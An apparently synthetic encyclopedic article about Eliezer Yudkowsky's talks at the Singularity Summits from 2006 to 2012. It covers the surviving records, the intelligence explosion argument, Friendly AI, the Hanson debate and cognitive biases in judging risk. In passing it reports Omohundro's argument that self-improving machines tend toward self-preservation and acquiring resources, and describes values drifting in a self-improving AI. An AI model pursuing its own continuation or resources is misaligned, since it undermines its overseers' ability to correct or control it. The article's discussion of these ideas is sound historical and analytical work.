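# Eliezer Yudkowsky's talks at the Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012

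## The Singularity Summits and the surviving record of Yudkowsky's talks

The Singularity Summits were annual public conferences about the future of artificial intelligence and other fast-moving technologies. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), organised all seven, from 2006 to 2012. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded SIAI in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Yudkowsky worked there as a research fellow. He gave six talks at the summits, two of them in 2007 and none in 2008 or 2012, and he also appears on three panels in the surviving lists.

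The speakers at the summits did not agree on the meaning of "singularity," a disputed word for a future break in history caused by technology, usually by minds smarter than human ones. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, forwarded the press release for the first summit to a mailing list. In it, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a period of technological change so rapid that it would transform human life irreversibly. He expected that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, which requires them to pass for human in conversation. In 1993, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had used the word more narrowly, for the creation of beings more intelligent than humans. Kurzweil used graphs to support his version, which concerns the speed of technology in general, but the single event Vinge described could come early or late regardless of those graphs. Yudkowsky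 (2007) sorted the meanings into three schools in an essay of September 2007, and one of his talks that month covered the same material.

The school he cared about most goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined a machine far better than any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Slashdot (2007), a technology news site, quoted the passage in connection with that year's summit.

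The weak point in the argument is the step from better design to an explosion. A machine might improve itself a little, then stall because the next improvement is harder. In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning roughly how much intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it already has to redesign itself. When an AI goes through this loop by itself, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement.

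Good's proviso about docility leads to Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI built so that its goals, and therefore its effects, are good for humanity. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) explains that an advanced AI could displace human civilisation as a mere side effect of using resources that people need to survive, such as carbon, oxygen or physical space. SIAI called this an existential risk, a risk to the survival of the human species. Self-improvement makes the problem harder, since a machine that can rewrite itself might also rewrite its goals. In a short introduction to the subject, Yudkowsky (2007) described his work as dealing with the stability of goals in self-modifying AI.

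### Seven editions

Accounts of who founded the summits differ slightly. *Singularity Summit*, MIRI's archive page for the conferences, lists MIRI itself, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The press release that Yudkowsky (2008) posted in *Singularity Summit 2008* lists Tyler Emerson in place of the institute. Emerson was SIAI's executive director at the time of the first summit, so the two versions largely agree.

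The first summit was a free, one-day event on Saturday 13 May 2006 in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted it, and the sponsors included SIAI and Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital. The organisers gave each main speaker a question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was asked whether superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, would reduce existential risks. Yudkowsky was asked, "How can we shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity?" The environmental writer Bill McKibben, who was sceptical of the enterprise, was to join from Maine by a life-size 3D video link.

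Growth after that was uneven. The second summit ran for two days in September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Modha, 2007) relayed an announcement of 17 speakers, and *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), a report for the magazine *Reason*, put attendance at about 600. In 2008 the conference shrank back to one day in a San Jose theatre, with registration capped at 500. The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reported that it sold out. From 2009 on, the summit ran for two days each year and alternated between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Forbes (2009) counted more than 800 people in New York at $498 a ticket, and MIRI gives "over 800" as the usual figure. A notice circulated at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, before a visit by SIAI staff gives "about 1,000", but that is SIAI's own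 publicity. The programme also grew, from 15 entries in MIRI's archive for 2006 to 31 for 2009.

The change was partly financial. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky warned readers that registration would now cost "actual money" because the earlier summits had succeeded with the media but not as fundraisers. According to a comment under the post, the Stanford event cost $110,000, all paid by SIAI and sponsors, and ticket sales in 2007 brought in only $50,000. For 2008, donors including Thiel promised to give two dollars for every dollar of registration fees.

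The official purpose of the summits in 2008 was to build "a visionary community" around long-term issues that might transform the world. In a 2012 newsletter, the institute counted them as "movement-building", work meant to produce supporters and a pool of possible researchers. The audience also included investors. Forbes met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they thought the Singularity vital to their long-term investments. In *Will machines outsmart man?*, a *Guardian* report, Grossman (2008) wrote that the talk of immortality gave the San Jose meeting "the feel of a religious movement", and quoted John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who called the singularity "nonsense".

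The economist Robin Hanson had a different complaint. In *Singularity PR Dupes?*, he noted that most of the distinguished names on a programme whose speakers match those of 2009 would talk on their usual topics. By his count, only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon would speak directly to the controversial claims, all three in favour, and Hanson himself was the only speaker somewhat against. If he was right, Yudkowsky's talks are among the few that show how the case for an intelligence explosion was presented from that stage.

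### What survives of each talk

Two lists cover the talks, and the table combines them. MIRI's archive page runs from 2006 to 2012 and shows which talks have an audio file and which have a transcript, but it marks none as having slides. An older index, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2011 and ends with that year.

| Date and place | Talks by Yudkowsky | Panels with Yudkowsky | Surviving record |
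|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006, Stanford | *The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion* | None listed by name | Audio, video, transcript |
| 8–9 September 2007, San Francisco | *Introducing the "Singularity": Three Major Schools of Thought*; *The Challenge of Friendly AI* | A dialogue with Ray Kurzweil, alongside Christine Peterson and James Hughes | Audio, video and transcript of both talks and the panel |
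| 25 October 2008, San Jose | None | None | None |
| 3–4 October 2009, New York | *Cognitive biases and giant risks* | *Changing the world*, with Peter Thiel and Aubrey de Grey | Audio, video and transcript of talk and panel |
| 14–15 August 2010, San Francisco | *Simplified humanism and positive futurism* | *Narrow and General Intelligence*, with John Tooby, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg | Talk: transcript, no audio. Panel: audio and video |
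| 15–16 October 2011, New York | *Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence* | None | Audio, video, transcript |
| 13–14 October 2012, San Francisco | None | None | None |

People also wrote about some of the talks at the time. The video of the 2006 talk was online by April 2007, when the blog post *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007) embedded and summarised it, and in May Boing Boing (2007) pointed readers to recordings of the whole summit. IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) places the "three schools" talk on the first day, directly after the roboticist Rodney Brooks. A writer for The New Atlantis (2009) blogged the 2009 talk from the hall, without much sympathy, and The New Atlantis also covered the panel with Thiel and de Grey.

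MIRI's archive lists Yudkowsky's 2010 talk, but the 2011 forum index omits it while including the panel from the same summit. Only two of the 2010 talks in MIRI's archive lack an audio file, Yudkowsky's and one by José Cordeiro on energy, and both are missing from the forum index. The index was a list of video links, so its compiler probably left them out because there was no recording to link to, not because Yudkowsky's talk never happened. MIRI's archive is also incomplete, since it omits a 2010 debate between the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and the biologist Dennis Bray that the forum index includes.

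### The missing years

Both lists have omissions, so the lack of a 2008 entry needs checking against another source. Yudkowsky was meant to appear. The press release he posted lists him among 21 speakers, as does *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, the registration notice Klein (2008) sent out at the end of August. MIRI's archive has recordings of 17 of the 21, but not of Yudkowsky, Thiel, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky or the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy.

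People who were in the theatre wrote about the day at some length. The morning after, Wood (2008) went through the programme talk by talk in *The Singularity will go mainstream*. His post, his replies to comments and Grossman's article in the *Guardian* together mention 15 of the 17 recorded speakers and none of the missing four. Modha (2008), who also spoke that day, named several other speakers in *Singularity Summit 2008*, but not Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky may have said a few words from the stage that nobody wrote down, but it is much less likely that two lists and three accounts all missed a talk. He was probably announced but did not give a talk. Ben Goertzel, then SIAI's director of research, spoke about his own AI project, OpenCog.

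Yudkowsky's readers met that evening anyway. According to *San Jose Meetup, Sat 10/25 7:30pm*, 48 people turned up at a restaurant near the theatre. The writer Zack Davis skipped the summit but went to the meetup, where he recalls first meeting Michael Vassar, who later became SIAI's president (Davis, 2025).

Yudkowsky appears not to have spoken at the 2012 summit, though the evidence for that year is thinner. RoboticsTomorrow's *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012) listed twelve confirmed speakers in June, and he was not among them. MIRI's archive has no talk by him from that summit either. The institute's speaker was its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, who gave *The Singularity, Promise and Peril*. Yudkowsky was still with the institute, and in November he spent a week at SIAI's Berkeley office working with Paul Christiano and two others on a mathematical problem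 in Friendly AI.

### The transcripts

Most of the quotable text from the summits comes from transcripts made by volunteers. By September 2007, a group called the People Database Project had transcribed Bostrom's 2006 talk, and IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) republished the transcript. By 2011, transcription was a standard task for SIAI volunteers. They had no official place to claim a talk, so they announced their choices in the comments under the forum index and hoped nobody else was transcribing the same one. One volunteer promised four talks from 2008 by 1 December 2011 and delivered on time. Another worked through the 2009 list in order and finished six talks at the end of January, a month late.

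The two volunteers in that thread reported finishing ten transcripts that have no transcript mark in MIRI's archive, so a missing mark there does not prove that no transcript was made. More seriously, a volunteer mentioned rewording the Bostrom talk to almost a third of its length, because speech is a slow way to convey information, and asked whether people would like other talks done the same way. There is no sign that anyone did this to Yudkowsky's talks, but a transcript from this effort may not be verbatim. It is safest to check the wording against the audio, though the archive has none for the solo talk of 2010.

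Some of the links have lasted better than others. In 2011, commenters found three that a stray character had broken, and the compiler repaired them. MIRI's archive page is still online, as are some individual transcripts. One is *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (Vinge, 2012), a shared document that credits its transcribers, Ethan Dickinson and Jeremy Miller. Other sites also host copies, including an unrelated transcript site that has a talk Salamon gave in 2009.

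### The sale

At the end of 2012, SIAI sold the summits to Singularity University, a Californian education company that Kurzweil had co-founded and whose launch Peter Diamandis had announced from the summit stage in 2008. Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had acquired the conference, together with the Singularity Institute brand and web domain. SIAI confirmed the sale in its December newsletter, saying it would change its name to reduce confusion, stay on as co-producer in some later years, and put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". Neither announcement gave a price. Muehlhauser told supporters that the years of movement-building had gone "Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

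The new name followed on 30 January 2013, when MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan. A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) introduced a new website that included the archive of summit videos, audio and transcripts. The conference faded from view under its new owner. When Davis wrote to a *New York Times* reporter in 2025, he assumed the reporter had not heard of the Singularity Summit since the sale.

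## The 2006 and 2007 talks on self-improving AI and the meaning of "Singularity"

The organisers of the first summit had asked Yudkowsky how to shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity. His talk, *The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion*, seems to have dealt mostly with why there was anything to shape. The blog post *The Explosion of Intelligence* summarises the video and adds a passage "from the speech", though it reads more like a written abstract. The post's argument has four steps.

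People usually picture intelligence as a line from low IQ to high IQ, with a slow learner at one end and a genius at the other. Yudkowsky drew a much longer line that starts with the lowest life forms, with mice and lizards far down and all humans within one short stretch. He argued that people overlook this because they live among other humans and so notice only the small differences between them. On the IQ scale, a machine smarter than any person looks like a slightly better professor, but the longer scale gives no reason to expect progress to stop at the top of the human range.

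The next step in Yudkowsky's argument is that intelligence is the source of human power over the world. In a five-minute introduction he wrote in 2007 for a different, small conference, he asked listeners to associate intelligence with humans as opposed to chimpanzees, rather than with college professors. He counted social skills as intelligence too, because they "reside in the brain, not the kidneys".

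The next step in the argument is Good's feedback loop, in this case in an AI that can rewrite its own source code. Yudkowsky concluded that this could reshape the universe more than everything humans had done, and that it was "the responsibility of this generation to shape the intelligence explosion". In a preview of the summit on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, he said that the result could be very good, or "very, very bad if we get it wrong".

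The scale is the easiest part of the argument to criticize, because it is not obvious what single quantity a lizard and a physicist have different amounts of. But the argument does not depend on exact positions on the scale, only on the observation that a difference between human brains and other brains had enormous effects. A harder problem is that humans also needed language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to reach the Moon, and a new machine might need a great deal of both before it could improve itself much.

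### The "three schools" talk

Yudkowsky spoke on both days of the 2007 summit. In his first talk, *Introducing the "Singularity": Three Major Schools of Thought*, he tried to stop people from using the word "Singularity" for three different ideas. Three people in the audience wrote about the talk: Ronald Bailey for *Reason*, Anne Corwin for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and David Orban, who took notes on his blog during the talk.

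According to Bailey, Yudkowsky traced the word "Singularity" to Vinge's difficulty, as a novelist, in writing convincingly about a future with minds so advanced that humans would be like ants to them. Vinge compared that future to a black hole, whose event horizon hides whatever lies beyond it. Yudkowsky called this the Event Horizon school. He also described the Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, and the Intelligence Explosion school, which goes back to Good. He said the schools "don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other".

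To show what a faster mind would mean, Yudkowsky imagined a brain running a million times faster than a human one. It would do a year of thinking in a little over 31 seconds, and more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day. The arithmetic is correct, but the speedup applies only to thinking. If one per cent of the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments that can't be sped up, the whole project can go at most about 100 times faster, however fast the thinking gets.

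Yudkowsky also thought a breakthrough in theory could bring smarter-than-human AI within reach of existing machines. In support, he cited a comparison of progress in software and hardware by Geordie Rose, a founder of the quantum computing company D-Wave (Orban, 2007, *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*). Wood (2008), in *Anticipating the singularity*, quoted a passage by Yudkowsky that gives the figures for factoring a 75-digit number. IBM's Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer of 2007, would need ten years with an algorithm from 1977, while an Apple II, a home computer of 1977, would need three years with an algorithm from 2007. If running time simply scales with the speed of the machine, thirty years of better algorithms helped about 3.3 times as much as the step from a home computer to a supercomputer. Factoring is a precisely defined problem on which mathematicians made unusual progress,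 so the ratio may not carry over to AI.

Yudkowsky was not predicting an intelligence explosion soon. In the questions afterwards, according to Orban's notes, he said that a billion operations per second might be enough for one, but that writing such a program would take another hundred years' worth of science. AI developers have since used vastly more computing power instead.

### The essay on the same theme

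Later that month Yudkowsky (2007) published an essay on the three schools. It gives each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
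| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that improve minds create a positive feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and the process soon reaches superintelligence | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

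Yudkowsky already distinguished core claims from strong claims in the talk. Orban noted that criticism of the "bold thesis" of accelerating change need not apply to its core, and Corwin, writing for IEET, quoted Yudkowsky as saying that the schools can "support or contradict each other's core or bold claims". Yudkowsky was more definite in the essay, writing that the core claims all support each other while the strong claims "tend to contradict each other". He also complained about people who mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste", and about a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", in which some unspecified huge thing is about to happen.

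He illustrated the contradiction between the three claims with a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. If superhuman AI arrives in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, the remaining 54 years allow 27 doublings, so the forecaster predicts chips about 134 million times better than those of 2045. On the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, that forecast is far too cautious. If the new designers think a million times faster and a doubling takes two years of thought, the next doubling takes about a minute plus whatever time the factory needs. On the strong Event Horizon claim, nobody can say anything about 2099.

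The conflict disappears for earlier dates, though. A forecast that AI will arrive in 2045 is compatible with total ignorance about what happens in 2046. The strong Event Horizon claim is also a problem for Yudkowsky. If a superintelligence's actions were unpredictable in every respect, nobody could build one and expect it to be good for humanity. His comparison with the chess computer Deep Blue suggests an answer, because a spectator who cannot guess its next move can still predict that it will win. Building Friendly AI requires that weaker kind of prediction, about the outcome rather than each step.

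The strong Intelligence Explosion claim has a number in it. Yudkowsky compared the process to nuclear fission, with each improvement in intelligence triggering on average more than 1.000 further improvements of similar size. He did not work it out, but the arithmetic is short. Let each improvement trigger k more. One initial improvement then leads to k in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on:

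1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), when k is below 1.

For k = 0.9 the total is 10, and for k = 0.99 it is 100. In both cases the process fades out. At k = 1 every round adds one more improvement, and the total keeps growing unless it reaches a physical limit. At k = 1.1 the fiftieth round after the first improvement alone brings about 117 improvements. A small difference in k around 1 therefore determines whether a machine improves somewhat or its improvement runs away.

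The sum illustrates the claim but doesn't support it, because it assumes that k stays the same. k may start above 1 and fall below it as easy improvements run out. The sum also leaves out time. If each round takes twice as long as the one before, a process with k = 1 will go on forever and still look like stagnation. Yudkowsky later studied k in a more general form, as the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

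The philosopher David Chalmers, who spoke at the 2009 summit, recommended the taxonomy in his own analysis of the singularity. He used the word in Good's sense, to mean an intelligence explosion, whether or not the machines also keep getting faster.

### The talk on Friendly AI and the panel

Yudkowsky's second talk of 2007, *The Challenge of Friendly AI*, came near the end of the second day. Bailey reports one argument that fits its subject, though he does not say which of the two talks it came from. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine what values the ancient Greeks would have tried to build into an AI. Bailey concluded that such a machine would have vetoed modern civilisation, which outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

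The example counts against the most obvious way to make an AI safe, writing down the right values and making them permanent. The Greeks would have done so in good faith, but their list would have protected slavery because they did not see it as a mistake, and people today presumably make mistakes they do not see either. Letting the machine revise its values freely is no better, because a revision can make values worse, and someone has to supply the standard for judging whether a change is an improvement. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later post, Yudkowsky described an outcome that combines both failures. Researchers with shallow insight build an AI, its values drift while it improves itself haphazardly, and once it can improve itself reliably, the drifted values become permanent.

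By Bailey's account, another speaker, J. Storrs Hall, thought fixed rules useless for an AI that could edit its own code, and wanted something like a conscience that extends rules to new cases. Stephen Omohundro, who also spoke, argued that self-improving machines would tend towards efficiency, self-preservation, creativity and acquiring resources, and suggested teaching them the highest human values. The Greek example is a problem for both proposals, because a conscience or a set of highest values taken from Athens would have allowed slavery.

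In his short introduction for the small conference, Yudkowsky explained why he thought the machine's design mattered so much. He said that all humans share one mental architecture and occupy "one small dot" in the space of possible minds, while AI is everything outside the dot. He considered it a mistake to ask what "an AI" would do, because different AIs would do different things. He imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails a laboratory to order some proteins, and within days has machines that build at the scale of molecules. Whether it then feeds the hungry or wipes out humanity would depend, in his view, on how it was made.

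Even if a machine had good goals, other dangers would remain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a much later paper from the research group Forethought, lists several, including a takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence, new weapons, and unsettled questions about the rights of digital beings.

After the talk, Yudkowsky joined a panel with Christine Peterson, of the nanotechnology think tank Foresight, and the sociologist James Hughes. MIRI lists the three under "A dialogue with Ray Kurzweil", but Galili's (2007) list of recordings, posted that month, has a "Fifth Panel Discussion" with these three and a separate item for Kurzweil, so the archive may have combined two sessions. Bailey reports that Kurzweil appeared by video link, expected a $1,000 laptop to have enough power to simulate a human brain within 15 years, and expected AI before 2030. Bailey doesn't quote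 anything Yudkowsky said to Kurzweil. The two men differed on a point that matters for Friendly AI. In Kurzweil's future, people add computer intelligence to themselves until they become the superintelligent AIs, so there is less need to worry about a separate machine's goals.

### Norvig's doubts about acceleration

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, opened the second day with evidence against the idea that everything is speeding up. Farber (2007), in *Google co-evolving with the Web*, reported him as saying that the American economy shows constant exponential growth and no great acceleration. Bailey puts world growth at about 1.6 per cent a year over the past century and also reports no acceleration in life expectancy. At that rate, output keeps doubling roughly every 44 years.

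Norvig had also looked for signs of a coming breakthrough in AI itself. *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), a blog report of the talk, describes how he searched Google Scholar for papers containing "AI" and "unlike previous". Claims of novelty looked much the same from 1968 onwards, and he concluded that the field was not on the verge of anything major. The test is amusing but weak, because authors call their work new whether or not the field is doing well.

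Kurzweil replied that his projections concern information technology in general, not the whole economy, and that GDP misses improvements in quality. Bailey's report compares an Apple II, which cost about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, with a new iMac at $1,149. The reply is fair about computers, but it partly concedes the point, because a Singularity that transforms all of human life must eventually affect more than the computer industry.

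Norvig's figures are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument. An intelligence explosion needs machines that can improve machines, and a century of growth without them is little evidence of what would happen with them. The search for breakthroughs is relevant only to when such machines might arrive. Norvig also listed requirements for general AI, including probabilistic logic and learning from large amounts of data, which turned out to matter much more than the logic.

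### The dispute with Hanson

Robin Hanson accepted that AI could transform the economy but doubted that one project could quickly get ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. In the book they made from the exchange, the question is whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom".

Hanson argues from history. Farming and industry each raised the growth rate of the world economy, but the people who started them did not end up owning the world. Progress came from many small innovations, which spread as people copied and traded. He argues that an AI project would likewise depend on other people's work. In terms of the sum above, k might exceed 1 for the whole economy while staying well below 1 for any single machine in it.

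Yudkowsky answered by comparing humans with other apes. Fairly modest changes to the brain in one line of apes gave humans control of the planet, and other apes could not trade for a share of the advantage. He argued that a machine that rewrites its own thinking would have a tighter feedback loop than any farmer or factory owner had. His argument did not require a takeoff within a week. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he allowed that one lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". This makes his position easier to defend, but two years also gives competitors time to copy, as Hanson expected them to do.

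Neither the comparison with apes nor Hanson's comparison with past revolutions settles the matter. Human dominance took many thousands of years and drew on shared culture, and the tools of the farming and industrial revolutions could not design better tools. The two debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than those in the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and trailed by 32 to 33 afterwards. Hanson played down his win, remarking that contrarians usually win such debates.

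### Self-improvement in 2026

AI developers now use their own models to write code and to help with the research behind the next models. This is a different form of the feedback loop in the 2006 talk, where Yudkowsky described a program rewriting its own source code. Now people and models together train the next model, inside companies with close competitors. That fits Hanson's picture of many contributors, although a firm whose own models speed up its research also has the kind of local advantage he doubted. Faster research would not by itself show which side of the threshold the process is on, because in the simple sum even k = 0.5 doubles the total before the process fades out.

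## The 2009 and 2010 talks on human error, catastrophic risk and humanism

Yudkowsky's 2009 talk in New York, *Cognitive biases and giant risks*, tried to explain why people don't spend a great deal on preventing technology from wiping out humanity. The fullest account is a post The New Atlantis (2009) published from the hall. *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), a post on another blog, gives the reporter's name as Schulman.

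According to Schulman, Yudkowsky began with a long list of cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. He dwelt on the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more believable when it has more details, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to be true. He then turned to everyday risks, where people wrongly think homicide kills more often than stomach cancer.

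He argued that people make several of these errors at once when they think about extinction. They fall for detailed stories about the future, and they have trouble grasping scale. Nobody remembers an extinction, so no example comes to mind, and future technologies are hard to imagine. People also conform. In the bystander effect, a person in a crowd is less likely to help than a person alone. Yudkowsky ended by asking why Americans spent millions on football and so little on existential threats of every kind, and answered that they are crazy.

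The talk lasted about 20 minutes, too short for much detail on the psychology. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a book chapter on the same subject, gives more. It contains the comparison of homicide with stomach cancer, which comes from a 1978 study of how people estimate causes of death. Participants also thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely matched the newspapers' selection of which deaths to report, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

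The chapter also gives the example of people on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. When dams stop the small floods, people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up. By the same reasoning, a species that has survived everything so far will underestimate the chance of something it can't survive.

### Linda, the die and the birds

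Schulman's report does not mention the chapter's two best-known experiments, which are the main evidence for two of the biases Yudkowsky named, so it is unclear whether he used them on stage.

In the first, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 88 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared about discrimination as a student. The students ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-nine per cent ranked the second of these above the first. This is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

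When Yudkowsky posted this part of the chapter, Loosemore (2006) objected on a mailing list in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*. He argued that in ordinary conversation people would take "bank teller" in this question to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and that on that reading the students made no mistake. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that this was an old hypothesis and that experiments had refuted it many times.

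One of those experiments used a die with four green faces and two red ones. The experimenters would roll it 20 times, and 125 students each bet on one of three sequences, to win $25 if it turned up:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

Sixty-five per cent of the students chose the second sequence. But the second is the first with a green added in front, so the first appears whenever the second does. The first wins about one time in eight and the second about one in twelve. The students could not have misread "bank teller" here, and they had money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge by resemblance, and the second sequence looks more like what a mostly green die would produce.

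The die experiment shows that people can make the error even when the wording is clear. It does not prove that all the students in the Linda experiment made the same mistake. Wording does matter, since far fewer people get the Linda question wrong when asked how many of a hundred women like her are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

In the experiment on scale, researchers asked people how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for nets over oil ponds where migrating birds drown. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

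Each person saw only one number, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. People who don't know how many migrating birds there are may also struggle to judge whether 20,000 is a lot. The argument therefore depends on the chapter's other examples, which concern human lives. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the stated risk of death raised the amount people would pay only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Another study varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect. The chapter also quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million".

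Both biases affect how people judge the risk of extinction, though the conjunction fallacy does so less directly. A detailed story about one disaster, such as a war with a particular country and weapon, will seem more likely than it is. The total risk may seem less likely than it is, because it combines many possible disasters, any one of which would be enough. Yudkowsky notes that people underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events will happen when each has a probability of 10 per cent. If the events are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. With plans, people overestimate the chance that every step will work. Seven independent steps that each work 90 per cent of the time will all work only about 48 per cent of the time, so a reassuring argument that depends on seven things going right deserves less trust than it usually gets.

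### What the audience made of it

Two other listeners summarised the talk very differently. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, a blog post for *Discover*, reduced it to "Most people are stupid" and a recommendation to read the standard collection of papers on the subject. Notaro (2009), in *Singularity Summit Coverage*, thought the talk was great and took from it that intelligence doesn't guarantee rationality, though education can help. He was less sure how it related to AI, and wondered whether Yudkowsky meant that a conscious AI would share some human stupidity.

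Schulman found the speaker condescending. The chapter is more careful on this point than the talk seems to have been. It warns that knowledge of biases is dangerous to people who use it only against their opponents, since they can then dismiss any argument they dislike. In the studies it cites, politically knowledgeable people were more prone to this because they knew more that they could use to argue back.

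Schulman also objected to the argument itself. He called the conjunction fallacy a "ridiculous example", because "plausible does not mean probable". He wrote that people believe a story more readily when they hear reasons for what happened, and that this is rational because effects have causes.

Another experiment in the chapter tests almost exactly this. One group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break that year, and gave significantly higher probabilities. A forecaster who learned that Russia had invaded Poland should certainly raise the probability of a break, since an invasion would be an excellent reason for one. But the invasion was itself only a possibility, so the probability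 of both events could be tiny even if the probability of a break given an invasion was close to 1. Schulman is probably right about why the longer story appeals to people, but the forecasters had to give probabilities, and the ones they gave were wrong.

His objection about values is better. He argued that people disagree about what counts as an existential threat and how much to spend on it, and that scientists can't settle such questions for everyone else because the answers depend on values. The experiments can show that people misjudge how often something happens, or that their answers hardly change when the number of deaths does, but experiments on birds or dice can't determine what share of its income a country should spend on preventing extinction. Still, part of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a given virus could kill everyone, and people who get the facts wrong will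 make a worse decision by their own standards.

Schulman then defended football, writing that if people spent all their money on preventing extinction, they would lose sight of what they live for. But by Schulman's own account, Yudkowsky complained that spending on existential threats was very small, which is not the same as asking people to spend everything on them. A reader made this point in a comment on the post, comparing such spending to home insurance, which a sensible owner buys without giving up the rest of life. The comparison makes Yudkowsky's case look slightly stronger than it is, because insurers have records of past fires to work from, which have no equivalent for extinction.

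A stronger reply to the football example, which Schulman did not make, is that someone who buys a ticket gets to see the match, while someone who pays to make extinction less likely gets the same protection as everyone who paid nothing. Rational people could therefore spend far too little on preventing extinction, each leaving it to the others. If that is the main cause, lessons in probability won't help much, and governments would have to raise the money through taxes, as they do for armies. The gap between the two budgets is therefore only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's diagnosis.

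*Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a Foresight Institute post probably written by J. Storrs Hall, argued against Yudkowsky that if people make such poor decisions, that is one of the best arguments for building AI as fast as possible and using it without delay. The roboticist Ron Arkin had said something similar about robots on the battlefield, where human soldiers behave so badly ("It's a low bar") that even an error-prone machine could do better.

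This works for narrow tasks with a clear right answer. A simple program would never fail the bet on the die. But a program that calculates probabilities perfectly still needs goals, and the experiments give no reason to think that people would choose those well. The bar also applies to the people who build an AI and decide that it is ready. They have the same biases as soldiers and voters, including overconfidence, which is a reason to go slowly. In one study in the chapter, people were asked which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time.

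### "Changing the world"

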